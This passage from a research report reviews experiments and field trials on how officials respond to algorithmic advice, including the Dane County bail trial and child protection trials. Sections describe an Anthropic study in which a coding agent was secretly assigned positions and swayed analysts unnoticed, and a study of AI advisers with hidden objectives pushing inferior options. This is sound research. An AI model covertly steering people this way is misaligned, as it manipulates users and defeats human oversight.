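Experiments with professionals are rarer, since judges and police officers are harder to recruit than online workers. In 2020, Jennifer Skeem, Nicholas Scurich and John Monahan published an experiment with 340 American judges. Each judge read about an invented defendant who was relatively poor or relatively affluent, and some also received risk assessment information.

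| Defendant | Judges choosing incarceration without risk information | Judges choosing incarceration with risk information |
|---|---|---|
| Relatively poor | About 46% | About 61% |
| Relatively affluent | About 60% | About 44% |

The assessment reversed the disparity between rich and poor defendants, but the rate of incarceration averaged over both groups barely changed. An analyst looking only at the average would have wrongly concluded that judges ignored the assessment. One explanation is that judges treat poverty as a reason for leniency when they focus on blame, and as a sign of danger when they focus on reoffending. If so, the risk information shifted their attention from blame to reoffending, and training them to check the score for errors would not prevent that shift.

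Friso Selten, Marcel Robeer and Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen tested Dutch police officers with a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. They varied whether the recommendation matched the officers' intuitive professional judgement and whether the system explained it. Officers trusted and followed recommendations that agreed with their own judgement. Explanations had no effect on trust.

This is not necessarily a bias, because an experienced officer has some reason to doubt an odd recommendation and could catch a faulty one by doing so. But software cannot correct the mistakes of an officer who follows it only when it confirms what they already think.

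The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to test whether human oversight prevents discrimination by AI systems. Participants made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a generic AI system that discriminated or one that researchers had programmed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow either system, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination by the generic one. The fair system led to less gender bias, although participants' own biases still affected the results.

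In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and their answers suggested that they needed guidance on when to override the AI. Reviewing cases one at a time may also make oversight harder, because a recommendation to reject one woman can look reasonable, and the discrimination may be visible only when many men and women are compared. The participants worked in business, so the experiment is indirect evidence about officials, but it does test human oversight, the safeguard that Article 14 of the AI Act relies on.

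### Caseworkers and chatbot answers

A chatbot that answers questions about benefit rules gives text instead of a score, but researchers can still measure over-reliance on it if the questions have right answers. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the American food benefit. These caseworkers are not government officials and do not decide applications.

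The researchers built a bank of 770 multiple-choice questions, based partly on mistakes that government auditors had found in real SNAP cases. Two experts checked each answer. Every caseworker took a 45-question test. A control group of 31 saw only the questions, while the other 94 also saw what looked like a chatbot's suggestion. The researchers prepared correct and incorrect suggestions in advance and varied the chatbot's overall accuracy from 53% to 100%.

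Caseworkers who saw no chatbot suggestions answered 49% of the questions correctly. Those with a chatbot that was 53–73% accurate scored 57%, and those with one that was 96–100% accurate scored 76%. To separate the effects of good and bad advice, Gosciak and colleagues compared answers on the 35 questions for which some participants saw an incorrect suggestion.

| Questions | Correct answers with no suggestion | Correct answers after a correct suggestion | Correct answers after an incorrect suggestion |
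|---|---|---|---|
| All 35 | 38% | 72.9% | 18.5% |
| The 20 hardest | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% |

Incorrect suggestions reduced accuracy most on the four easy questions. Caseworkers got 75% of these right without a suggestion, and an incorrect suggestion cut that share by about two thirds. This is over-reliance in the strict sense, because most of these caseworkers would have answered correctly alone. Caseworkers also often rejected good advice. Even when every suggestion in the test was correct, they got only 65% of the hard questions right.

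These figures also indicate how accurate a chatbot must be before it helps. If *a* is the share of its suggestions that are correct, caseworkers' expected accuracy on the 35 questions is 72.9*a* + 18.5(1 − *a*) per cent. This exceeds 38% once *a* is above about 0.36. A similar calculation for the easy questions gives a threshold of a little over 80%, but this is a rough estimate because there are only four of them. A real chatbot that the company Nava built for these caseworkers was 85% accurate on the study's multiple-choice questions and 76% accurate on a sample of 89 questions asked in open-ended form. An agency might therefore do better to offer such a tool for unfamiliar rules than for questions its staff already answer well.

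Caseworkers could not tell accurate chatbots from inaccurate ones. The correlation between their estimates of a chatbot's accuracy and its true accuracy was 0.04, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. They also did not agree significantly more often with more accurate chatbots. How much they relied on the suggestions seems to have depended mostly on their general willingness to agree.

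The size of the benefit is less certain. Gosciak and colleagues asked participants not to use Google or other tools, which a caseworker could normally consult. This probably lowered the control group's score and exaggerated the gain from the chatbot.

### Randomising which option an assistant favours

Many tasks have no agreed answer to check an assistant's text against. An official drafting a decision may have to choose between two reasonable ways of measuring income, or decide which of two conflicting statements deserves more weight. A researcher can still measure the assistant's influence by secretly assigning it a side to favour.

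In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic published *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, which reports a trial that used this method. The researchers recruited 50 professional analysts with experience of causal inference, the statistical study of cause and effect. The analysts' task resembled policy work, but they were not officials. Each spent about an hour using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to evaluate an advice programme for a fictional farming cooperative, and then recommended whether to expand or close the programme.

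The analysis involved four choices with two defensible options each. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists them:

- whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost
- which of two statistical comparisons to use
- whether to cover all member farms or only those enrolled in the programme
- whether to weight farms equally or by production

A random draw with even odds decided which option the agent would favour for each choice and for the final recommendation. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for that option and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

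Across the four analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time. A coin flip determined that option, so participants who ignored the agent would still have matched it half the time. If nobody reacted against the agent, the coin flip determined 72% of decisions, and half of the remaining 28% matched by chance (72 + 14 = 86). The study's main estimate is also 72 percentage points.

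The effect on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 points, and not statistically significant (p = 0.069). But the agent's earlier positions seem to have shaped the recommendation indirectly. Someone who knew only which sides the agent had taken on the four analytical choices could have predicted the recommendations of 82% of participants, compared with 61% by always guessing the more common one. This exploratory comparison needs confirmation, but it suggests that researchers who record only the final decision can miss much of an assistant's influence.

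Few participants showed any sign of noticing this influence. Only 15% mentioned the agent when explaining their choices, though 77% repeated its arguments, sometimes almost word for word. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. An agency that asked its staff for written reasons would have seen little evidence that they had used the agent. *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), KIberblick's German account of the trial, reports that no participant suspected that anyone had set the agent's position in advance.

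In 77% of decisions, the agent stated its position before the participant had taken one, and many participants probably had no view yet. The 86% is therefore not the rate at which participants abandoned their own opinions. When they had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, they switched 60% of the time. Because both options were defensible, the trial measures influence rather than over-reliance.

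The trial had several limitations. It used one task with synthetic data, and participants knew the methods but not farming. Nearly a third had two years' experience or less. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 people had started. The agent also had instructions to take a side, which an ordinary assistant would not. However, without those instructions, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If thousands of officials used such a system, it could push them all in the same direction, whereas their own preferences would have differed.

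Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes a related experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues, in which some options were clearly worse. The 233 participants rated options for consumer purchases or personal problems before and after consulting an AI adviser. Advisers with a hidden objective to promote an inferior option raised the odds that participants would prefer it by roughly five to eight times, yet at least three quarters of participants called these advisers helpful. Satisfaction surveys are therefore a poor way to detect bad advice, at least among consumers.

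The same method could test AI-written case summaries. A researcher could take a borderline asylum file, produce two accurate summaries that put different evidence first, and assign them to officials at random. If the decisions differed between the groups, the summaries had influenced them, even though neither contained a recommendation.

### Lay participants, thin files and conspicuous advice

Random assignment makes it clear what caused the differences in these experiments, but not whether officials would respond the same way at work.

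Using lay participants is the most obvious weakness, but it does not bias the results in a predictable direction. Training and experience may not protect officials from bad advice. Years of experience were only weakly related to accuracy in Gosciak and colleagues' experiment, and the judges in Skeem, Scurich and Monahan's experiment responded to risk information differently depending on the defendant's wealth. The Dutch civil servants were more sceptical of the algorithm than the citizens were, but they also took the survey at a different time.

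The limited information in the case files is a bigger problem. Participants in the Dutch experiment had one short evaluation and one number for each teacher. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that experiments make human and machine predictions comparable by simplifying the information that judges would have. Without private information, participants lose one of the best reasons to override a score, so overriding can look less sensible than it is. The stated quality of the advice can also be unrealistic. The Dutch participants read that their score was 95% accurate. In a systematic review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, real pretrial tools scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on a measure where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

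Participants face no consequences for bad decisions, so they lack a real judge's incentive to follow the score to avoid blame. Real consequences could also make officials read the file more carefully. In the chatbot study, 37% of caseworkers failed a demanding attention check. Gosciak and colleagues kept them in the main analysis, arguing that distracted participants better resemble caseworkers with competing demands on their time.

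Experiments also tend to make advice conspicuous. The Dutch participants saw the score in a small table beside the evidence that contradicted it, which encouraged them to compare the two. At work, a score may be one field among dozens on a screen, and the contradictory evidence may be on page 40 of the file. Advice had far more influence in the Anthropic trial, where it came up during a long conversation, than in the Dutch studies. The trial also differed from those studies in its participants, tasks and evidence against the advice, so presentation alone cannot account for the gap.

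Officials may also not look at the advice. In the chatbot experiment, suggestions appeared automatically beside each question, but a caseworker at work has to open the tool and type a question. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*, an evaluation of a chatbot for caseworkers in Los Angeles, reports that use tended to decline during a 14-week pilot in real work. A tool's effect on an agency's decisions depends on how often staff consult it and how they respond to its advice, and an experiment that shows everyone the advice measures only their response.

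## The randomised bail trial in Dane County, Wisconsin

A trial in a working court can randomise the advice while the defendants, files and consequences stay real. In 2017 a team led from Harvard Law School's Access to Justice Lab began one in Dane County, which includes Madison. A judge received a computer-generated risk assessment in about half of first bail hearings. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes it as the first real-world randomised trial of how algorithmic risk scores affect judges' decisions, though much older experiments in Manhattan and Philadelphia had tested bail guidelines.

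### How the Public Safety Assessment works

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses nine facts about a defendant:

- age at arrest
- whether the current charge is violent
- whether another charge was pending at the time
- any earlier misdemeanour conviction
- any earlier felony conviction
- any earlier violent conviction
- missed court hearings in the past two years
- missed court hearings before that
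- any earlier sentence to jail or prison

It does not use race or gender. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the weights on the facts it does use appear to come from logistic regression, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, and to have been rounded to whole numbers so that staff can add them up easily.

The tool scores the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest, each from 1 to 6, and gives a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a new arrest for violence. For the missed-court score, a pending charge adds one point, an earlier conviction adds one, and a single missed hearing in the past two years adds two. A defendant with all three has four points, which correspond to a score of 4 in the tool's conversion table.

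A second formula, the Decision Making Framework, turns these predictions into a recommendation. It combines the three scores with other information, such as the type of charge, and reflects the county's resources and its tolerance for misconduct. In Dane County it could recommend a signature bond or one of three levels of cash bail. With a signature bond, the defendant signs a promise to return to court and pays nothing. With cash bail, the defendant must deposit money with the court before release. The main analysis merges the three cash levels into one.

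The choice between cash bail and a signature bond does not determine whether a defendant goes home. Some defendants pay the cash bail and are released, while others receive a signature bond but stay in jail because immigration officials or another authority has asked the jail to hold them.

### From case number to outcome

The trial followed the court's ordinary routine:

1. A clerk gave each new case the next number in sequence. Nobody else knew the pending numbers, so prosecutors could not steer a case into either group.
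2. Court staff calculated the PSA for every case.
3. If the case number ended in an even digit, staff gave the judge a printout with the scores, the recommendation, and the age and criminal history behind them. If it ended in an odd digit, the judge received no printout.
4. The judge held the hearing and set the bail conditions.
5. Researchers used court and arrest records to find out whether the defendant missed court, was arrested again, or was arrested again for violence.

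The judge always had a police officer's sworn account of the incident. Defence lawyers sometimes added facts about the defendant's job, family and time in the area, and prosecutors sometimes gave more detail about the arrest or the defendant's record. The judge therefore had information that the PSA lacked, sometimes including the defendant's ties to the community, which the law required the judge to consider.

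Assignment ran for about 30 months, until the end of 2019, and researchers planned to follow each defendant for two years. The published analyses use the first 12 months of cases, with a year of follow-up. They include only each person's first case in the study, which leaves 1,891 hearings. An interim report, Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020), *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, describes the procedure and the relevant Wisconsin law.

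### How far the advice moved the judge

The records contain a recommendation for every case, including those in which the judge never saw it. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, give these counts:

| Judge's decision | Tool's recommendation | Without the advice | With the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 | 543 |
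| Signature bond | Cash bail | 195 | 162 |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 89 | 70 |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Total | | 943 | 948 |

The judge agreed with the tool in 659 of 943 cases (69.9%) without the advice and in 716 of 948 (75.5%) with it. Showing the advice therefore raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0 and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 10 points. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give 70% as the agreement rate for the assisted cases, but that is the rate for the unassisted ones.

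In most of the assisted cases where the judge agreed with the recommendation, the judge would have made the same decision without the advice. If the advice never led the judge to decide against the recommendation, it changed about one decision in 18.

The advice changed the judge's decisions in both directions. When the tool recommended cash bail, the advice raised the share of defendants given cash bail from 43% to 52%. When the tool recommended a signature bond, the advice lowered that share from 15% to 11%. These shifts almost cancelled out, and the judge granted 705 signature bonds in each group. Imai and colleagues therefore found little overall effect on the judge's decisions, and a county that monitored only its rate of cash bail would not have detected the shifts.

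### Measuring a change in errors that nobody can count

Agreement with the algorithm's advice does not show whether decisions improved. Ben-Michael and colleagues judge each decision by what the defendant would have done if released on a signature bond. A judge can therefore err by granting a signature bond to someone who goes on to misbehave, or by imposing cash bail on someone who would have behaved well without it.

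Records show the first kind directly but not the second, because nobody sees how a defendant given cash bail would have behaved with a signature bond. This is the selective labels problem. Some of these defendants pay and go home, but their later conduct shows only how they behave after paying.

Randomisation makes it possible to measure the *change* in needless cash bail all the same. Call a defendant harmless if he or she would stay out of trouble with a signature bond. Every harmless defendant receives either a signature bond or cash bail, so in each group

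share harmless = share harmless with a signature bond + share harmless with cash bail.

Nobody knows the share on the left. But the last digit of a case number has nothing to do with a defendant's character, so apart from chance the share must be the same in both groups. If the advice raises one term on the right, it must lower the other by the same amount:

change in needless cash bail = −(change in signature bonds followed by good behaviour).

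The records contain everything on the right of this second equation. (The 2025 article prints one line of the derivation without the minus sign, although its final theorem is correct.)

Imai and colleagues published outcome counts from a slightly earlier version of the data. These counts can serve as a worked example, with a new arrest as the outcome.

| | Without the advice | With the advice | Change in points |
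|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new arrest | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) | −1.07 |
| Signature bond, no new arrest | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) | +0.67 |
| Cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) | +0.39 |

The number of needless cash bails in the first column could be anything from almost none to all 238. Even so, the advice reduced their share by an estimated 0.67 percentage points (second row). The share of missed offenders fell by 1.07 points, so the total error rate fell by 1.74 points. Someone who thinks a needless cash bail is twice as bad as a missed offender can double the 0.67 before adding it to the 1.07.

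The argument assumes that the advice affects defendants' behaviour only through the judge's choice between a signature bond and cash bail. It would fail if the judge told defendants their scores and this frightened some of them into turning up to court. It would also fail if a high score led the judge to add drug testing or an order to stay away from the victim, since the analysis leaves out such conditions, a possibility Imai and colleagues acknowledge. The argument also assumes that seeing advice in some cases does not change how the judge decides cases without it, which may not hold when a tool is used repeatedly.

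### Accuracy with the advice

Ben-Michael and colleagues found no statistically significant change in missed offenders, needless cash bail or total errors. This held for men and women and for white and non-white defendants. They also found no sign that the tool's advice helped the judge decide better when to override it, whether it recommended cash bail or a signature bond.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this a null result from a "reasonably powered" trial. That description is fair for large effects, but the trial could easily have missed a small, useful one. In the worked example, a simple 95% confidence interval for the change in the error rate runs from a fall of about 9 percentage points to a rise of about 5.5. The advice changed only about 5.6% of decisions, so even if every change had corrected a mistake, this simple comparison could not have distinguished the improvement from chance.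 Ben-Michael and colleagues adjust for defendants' recorded characteristics, which should narrow the interval, and they describe their estimates as relatively precise.

The same calculation limits what the trial can show about over-reliance. The judge overrode the tool in a quarter of the assisted cases, so deference was not total. But we don't know whether the few decisions that did change were mostly corrections or mostly new mistakes.

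Showing the judge the PSA more selectively would not have helped much. Ben-Michael and colleagues searched for the best rule for when to show it, using new arrests as the outcome. Their rule would show it only when both numerical scores were fairly high and the violence flag was on. They estimate that this would reduce errors by one percentage point compared with never showing the PSA.

### The tool without the judge

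In the trial, the software never set bail on its own. Researchers can still compare it with the judge, because the two would have made the same mistakes wherever they agreed. The comparison therefore depends only on the cases where they disagreed, and the records cover most of those.

In the unassisted group, the judge granted signature bonds in 195 cases where the tool recommended cash bail, so the records show which of these defendants stayed out of trouble. If, for example, 120 did, the tool would have imposed needless cash bail on all 120. But it would also have avoided needless cash bail for some of the 89 defendants on whom the judge imposed it where the tool recommended a signature bond. Nobody knows how many of those 89 would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond, but even if all of them would have, the tool would have imposed needless cash bail on at least 31 more defendants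 than the judge did. This reasoning gives a range instead of a single figure, and Ben-Michael and colleagues use both groups to narrow it.

According to an analysis of the trial, the tool alone would have imposed substantially more needless cash bail than the judge, without missing significantly fewer offenders. For new arrests, the excess was clear among men and among non-white defendants, but uncertain among women and among white defendants.

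The evidence on total errors is weaker than the article's summary suggests. When the outcome is a new arrest, the tool's total error rate was significantly higher only among non-white defendants. Whether the judge does better overall depends on how bad a needless cash bail is compared with a missed offender. The data clearly favour the judge if it is at least 1.78 times as bad, and are inconclusive below that. An earlier version of the paper, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, reports corresponding thresholds of 1.63 for missed hearings and 0.35 for new violent arrests. The data never favoured the tool, even when the researchers treated a needless cash bail as only a hundredth as bad as a missed offender.

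The threshold for violence is low partly because few defendants were arrested again for violence. The tool recommended cash bail in 36% of cases and the judge imposed it in 25%, but only about 5% of defendants had such an arrest. Nearly every cash bail therefore counts as needless, so the stricter decision-maker will almost always look worse.

The fault may also lie more in the recommendation formula than in the scores, since a higher threshold for recommending cash bail would have produced fewer needless cash bail recommendations from the same predictions. Imai and colleagues reached a compatible conclusion using a different analysis. They estimated that a signature bond was the best decision in the vast majority of cases unless misconduct was considered much worse than an unnecessarily harsh decision, and that the tool's recommendation was only mildly informative about the exceptions.

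### A language model from 2024

The same method works for any rule that can produce a decision for each case, including one invented after the trial. Ben-Michael and colleagues applied it to Llama 3, an open-weight language model that Meta released in April 2024. They instructed the model to act as a Dane County judge, gave it each defendant's PSA inputs, and asked it to choose between release and cash bail and explain its choice. They told it to weigh the risk of unnecessary incarceration against the risks of missed hearings and new crimes, but did not specify how much weight to give each.

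Llama 3 would have imposed substantially more needless cash bail than the judge in every subgroup, without a significant reduction in missed offenders in most comparisons.

We can learn little about language models in general from this comparison, because newer systems have long since overtaken Llama 3 and the researchers used a single prompt. The model also lacked the police affidavits and lawyers' arguments that the judge had. A different instruction about the harm of jailing people who pose no danger might have made the same model more lenient. Since the trial data are public, other researchers can repeat the comparison with a current model at little cost.

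### The earlier analysis by type of defendant

Imai and colleagues had asked a more ambitious question of the same trial. They classified defendants by how they would behave under each possible bail decision, an approach that statisticians call principal stratification. In its simplest form there are three types:

| Type | With a signature bond | If detained | What good advice should do |
|---|---|---|---|
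| Safe | No misconduct | No misconduct | Make the judge more lenient |
| Preventable | Misconduct | No misconduct | Make the judge stricter |
| Risky | Misconduct | Misconduct | Depends on the costs of detention |

The data contain new arrests among people in jail, so misconduct is possible even in custody. For their estimates, Imai and colleagues separated bail of up to $1,000 from larger amounts, which splits the preventable type in two. They estimated that, for missed hearings, 67% of defendants were safe, 13% preventable and 20% risky.

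Across all defendants, the advice had little effect on decisions for any risk type, but its effect may have differed by gender. The share of women who received signature bonds was 79% without the advice and 84% with it, while the share of men was 74% without it and 72% with it. Differences of this size could be due to chance. In the full analysis, the advice seemed to make the judge more lenient towards women of every risk type and stricter towards men of the riskier types. This would widen an existing gap between men and women with the same risk, and the widening was statistically significant for violent arrests. The analysis showed no comparable effect on racial differences among men.

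These findings rest on stronger assumptions than the later ones. Nobody can observe a defendant's type, so Imai and colleagues estimated it from recorded characteristics, assuming that the records contained everything relevant the judge knew. But the judge also heard about jobs and families, which the records omit, so they tested how the results would change if unrecorded facts influenced both the judge's decision and the defendant's behaviour. The results held up fairly well, although those for women became very uncertain. Only 400 of the defendants were women, and 109 people of either sex were arrested again for violence.

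They also assumed that higher bail never causes misconduct. They concede that this could be wrong if the financial strain of raising the money leads a defendant to commit a crime.

The later analysis avoids these assumptions by considering only what defendants would do if given a signature bond. This makes its definition of a correct decision cruder, because cash bail counts as correct for a risky defendant even when it prevents nothing.

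### One judge and a printout

The same judge decided the cases in both groups, so differences between judges cannot explain the result. However, this also means the trial measured only one person's response to advice. The confidence intervals account for chance differences between defendants, but not for differences between judges. A newly appointed judge, or one who feared criticism for releasing the wrong person, might have followed the tool much more often.

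The printout also gave the judge a prediction, a recommendation and a summary of the defendant's record, so the 5.6-point effect is the combined effect of all three. To separate the recommendation's effect from the prediction's, as Albright tried to do in Kentucky, Dane County could have randomised a third version of the printout with the scores but no recommendation.

The PSA is a simple tool, and a judge who knows the defendant's record can guess much of what it would recommend. The judge's decisions matched its recommendations in 70% of cases even when the judge had not seen them. Software that was more accurate, or that used information the judge lacked, could have improved decisions more, but its mistakes might also have been harder to spot.

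The outcome data changed between the two analyses. The share of defendants recorded as missing court fell from 29% in the version Imai and colleagues used to 18% in the version used in the later work. The share arrested again fell much less, from 28% to 25%, so the revision is less likely to change the results for new arrests.

Observational studies cover far more courts than the Dane County trial, which has a much stronger design but covers only one courtroom. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2019 meta-analysis by Jodi Viljoen and colleagues. Across 22 observational studies, it found that risk assessment tools were associated with somewhat lower rates of incarceration and reoffending, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

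*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), submitted in January 2024, summarises the final report on the full trial. The 2025 article still relies on the interim data, which cover about 40% of enrolled cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues present its results as an illustration of their method, not as the trial's final analysis.

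## Randomised trials in job centres, child protection and tax offices

In Dane County, court staff handed the judge a printout of the algorithm's advice. Most agencies put the advice on a screen that officials can choose not to open, so the result of a trial in those agencies also depends on whether officials look at it.

Researchers also have to choose whether to randomise cases, officials or whole offices. If they randomise cases, an official who sees advice on some of them may apply its lessons to the others, which makes decisions in the two groups more alike. Randomising whole offices prevents this, but few agencies have enough offices for a fair comparison. Randomising officials is a compromise that works as long as managers do not steer difficult cases to one group.

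### Swiss caseworkers and software they could ignore

Caseworkers in Swiss job centres decide whether to send a jobseeker on a language course, to computer training or to a subsidised work placement. Jobseekers who refuse can lose their benefits for a time. In 2005 the government tested software in 21 offices to help caseworkers make this choice. Behncke, Frölich and Lechner (2009), in *Targeting Labour Market Programmes*, excluded caseworkers who did not want to take part, then randomised the rest within offices, giving 146 access to the software and 137 no access.

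The software predicted how many of the next 12 months each jobseeker would spend in stable employment under each type of programme. In one example, it predicted 6.7 months with no programme for now, 6.1 with computer training and 2.7 with a job-search course. The screen marked the statistically best options in green, in this case the first two. Caseworkers were advised to choose a green option, preferably the one with the highest figure, but they kept full discretion.

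The predictions covered 18,713 jobseekers, while the control group had 16,677. The researchers also calculated predictions for the control group without showing them to anyone, so they could compare agreement rates. These figures leave out Geneva, where caseworkers hardly ever opened the predictions:

| Caseworker's choice over 90 days | With access | Without access |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the highest prediction | 12% | 12% |
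| Matched any green option | 29% | 29% |

The advice had no detectable effect on caseworkers' decisions and no clear effect on employment. Caseworkers had not already been making the recommended choices, so the advice could have changed many of their decisions.

Low use of the predictions explains much of this. According to the system log, caseworkers opened them for only 37% of the jobseekers in the treatment group, and 21 caseworkers never opened any. Behncke and colleagues suggest that caseworkers either trusted their own experience more or feared that a later version of the system would be binding. Canada had abandoned a similar system before trying it in the field, partly because staff saw it as a threat to their jobs.

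Caseworkers may also have had goals other than the outcome the software predicted. In a survey about their main goal for low-skilled clients, around 40% of Swiss caseworkers chose improving the client's personal situation, 35% long-term employment and 25% a quick return to work. The software predicted only months of stable employment over the next year. This is an omitted-payoff problem, but most of the caseworkers' answers also differed from the priority set by Swiss law, which puts a quick return to work first and gives no weight to personal wellbeing.

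### The effect of offering a tool and the effect of using it

The Swiss comparison of caseworkers with and without access to the software measures the effect of offering it. The effect of using it could be larger, because the comparison includes jobseekers whose predictions nobody opened.

Researchers cannot find the effect of using a tool by comparing the cases in which officials opened it with the cases in which they did not. A caseworker might look up predictions mainly for people who are hard to place, and those people would do worse whatever the software predicted. Random assignment offers a way round this. Suppose that the control group cannot use the tool, and that access makes no difference when the official does not look. Then the whole difference between the groups must come from the cases in which officials looked, so

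effect of using = effect of offering ÷ share of cases in which officials used the tool.

Among Swiss jobseekers who registered after the trial began, caseworkers with access to the predictions chose a green option for 28%, compared with 30% for caseworkers without access. If the 37% usage rate applied to these jobseekers too, the effect of using the predictions was −2 ÷ 0.37, or about −5 percentage points. Behncke and colleagues' estimate is also −5 points and is not statistically significant. Low usage therefore cannot fully explain the Swiss result, since even caseworkers who opened the predictions showed no sign of following them.

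An agency deciding whether to install an optional tool needs to know the effect of offering it, because some of its own staff will also ignore it. The effect of using the tool is more relevant to an agency that could persuade its staff to look at it. However, the formula gives the average effect only for cases in which officials chose to look, and they might respond differently if a manager made them open the tool every time.

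When few officials use a tool, the formula becomes almost useless. Suppose officials open a tool in 5% of cases and offering it changes decisions by 1 percentage point, with a margin of error of 2 points. Dividing both figures by 0.05 gives an estimated effect of 20 points, with a margin of error of 40 points.

In a trial reported in *Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms*, Abrams, Collopy and colleagues (2026) gave new software that predicted sentences to American public defenders, whom the state pays to represent people who cannot afford a lawyer. The public defenders hardly used it, and the researchers call the experiment a failure "in some regards". They take it as evidence that AI may change legal work more slowly than many people expect. The trial can support that conclusion, but it provides little evidence about how the predictions would affect defendants whose lawyers did consult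 them.

### A child protection trial in Colorado

Staff used a tool much more often in a large Colorado county, where child protection teams decide each weekday morning which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Teams of about five people read out the caller's account, look up the family's records and discuss the case until they agree. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, randomised households over 17 months from November 2020. The trial covered 4,681 children and about 170 workers.

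For households in the treatment group, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 for each child. The score predicted the chance that the agency would place the child in foster care within two years, from under 0.5% at a score of 1 to 48% at a score of 20. It relied mainly on the family's past contact with the agency, which workers could look up anyway. It did not use the new allegation, so the team always had important information that the software lacked. Workers did not have to consult the score, but they recorded it in their notes for at least 73% of the children for whom it was available.

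Grimon and Mills linked the agency's files to statewide hospital records. They combined six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment, such as visits for injuries and for exposure to drugs, into an index of harm. Offering the score reduced the index by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Dividing by 0.73 gives a reduction of about 0.07 standard deviations from using the score. Since workers may have looked at some scores without writing them down, the true reduction could be closer to 0.05.

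Injury admissions fell by 21%, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children. This fall (p = 0.068) and the fall in drug-related visits both narrowly miss the usual threshold for significance, and the other four components are even less certain, though all six moved in the same direction. The researchers had registered the six components before the trial but not the way they combined them, so the evidence for less harm is encouraging but not conclusive. Hospital records have a major advantage over the agency's own files because they cover children the agency never visited.

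### How outcomes can change without more agreement

With or without the score, the Colorado teams investigated about 30% of children. Having the score did not make them more likely to investigate children with high scores either. An analyst who measured only agreement with the software would have concluded that it had no effect.

An invented example shows how this can happen. A team receives 100 reports and can investigate 30, and the software flags 30 as high-risk. Without the software, the team investigates 10 flagged children and 20 others, so it agrees with the software in 60 cases (the 10 flagged children it investigates and the 50 unflagged children it doesn't). With the software, the team again investigates 10 flagged children and 20 others, but six children who were in danger replace six who were safe. Agreement is still 60%, although the team now investigates six more children in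 danger.

Grimon and Mills found evidence of a similar reallocation. Among children whom the teams decided not to investigate, the index of later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower in the treatment group, though this was significant only at the 10% level. Because no investigation followed these reports and random assignment made the two groups alike at the start, the likely explanation is that teams with the score were better at recognising which children were safe. Investigators also found injuries more often when they visited children in the treatment group, a rise of 5 percentage points from 6%.

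The discussion notes suggest that the score led teams to consider information it did not contain. Teams with access to the score were 4.3 percentage points more likely to use words about timing, such as "new" or "prior", and 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody. A high score based on a family's history may have prompted someone to ask what had changed since the last report. The notes are brief and selective, whereas *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (2026), by Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, uses verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions.

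Saved effort is another possible explanation. Nearly all the benefit came in complex cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes. A ready-made summary of the family's history could have left the team more time for the new allegation. Meetings did not get shorter, so any time saved went into other parts of the discussion. Grimon and Mills describe a trial of a similar tool at another agency, in which Maria Fitzpatrick and colleagues found slightly shorter discussions but had too little data to detect effects on children.

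The number itself may not have mattered much, since Grimon and Mills concede that any score, high or low, might have reminded workers to think about family history. For 11% of the treatment group, the score was temporarily unavailable when workers tried to view it, and these children did no better than the control group. This suggests that trying to open the tool was not enough, but it doesn't separate the effect of the number from the effect of a reminder. A third group of households, for whom workers saw a reminder to consider family history but no score, would have tested this.

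The response to the score was clearer in a second child protection trial. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) studied 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors decide which investigations need closer scrutiny. Supervisors who received a risk score with the usual case records placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and arranged more services for them. Decisions about lower-risk children changed little. Later reports of maltreatment fell.

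Some of that fall could result directly from the placements, because a child who has left home is no longer there for a teacher or neighbour to report. In Colorado, repeat reports did not fall significantly even though the hospital measure improved. Grimon and Mills argue that repeat reports are a noisy measure of children's safety, since they depend on who is watching the family.

Neither trial found that the score widened racial disparities. In Colorado, teams without the score investigated low-scoring Black children far more often than other low-scoring children, and the gap largely disappeared when teams had the score. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups in this comparison had little more than 20.

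Agreement can also rise without any visible change in outcomes, as it did in Dane County. New mistakes may cancel out corrections, or the changed decisions may be between options with similar results, such as two training courses that are equally useful to a jobseeker.

### Two scores for the same applicant

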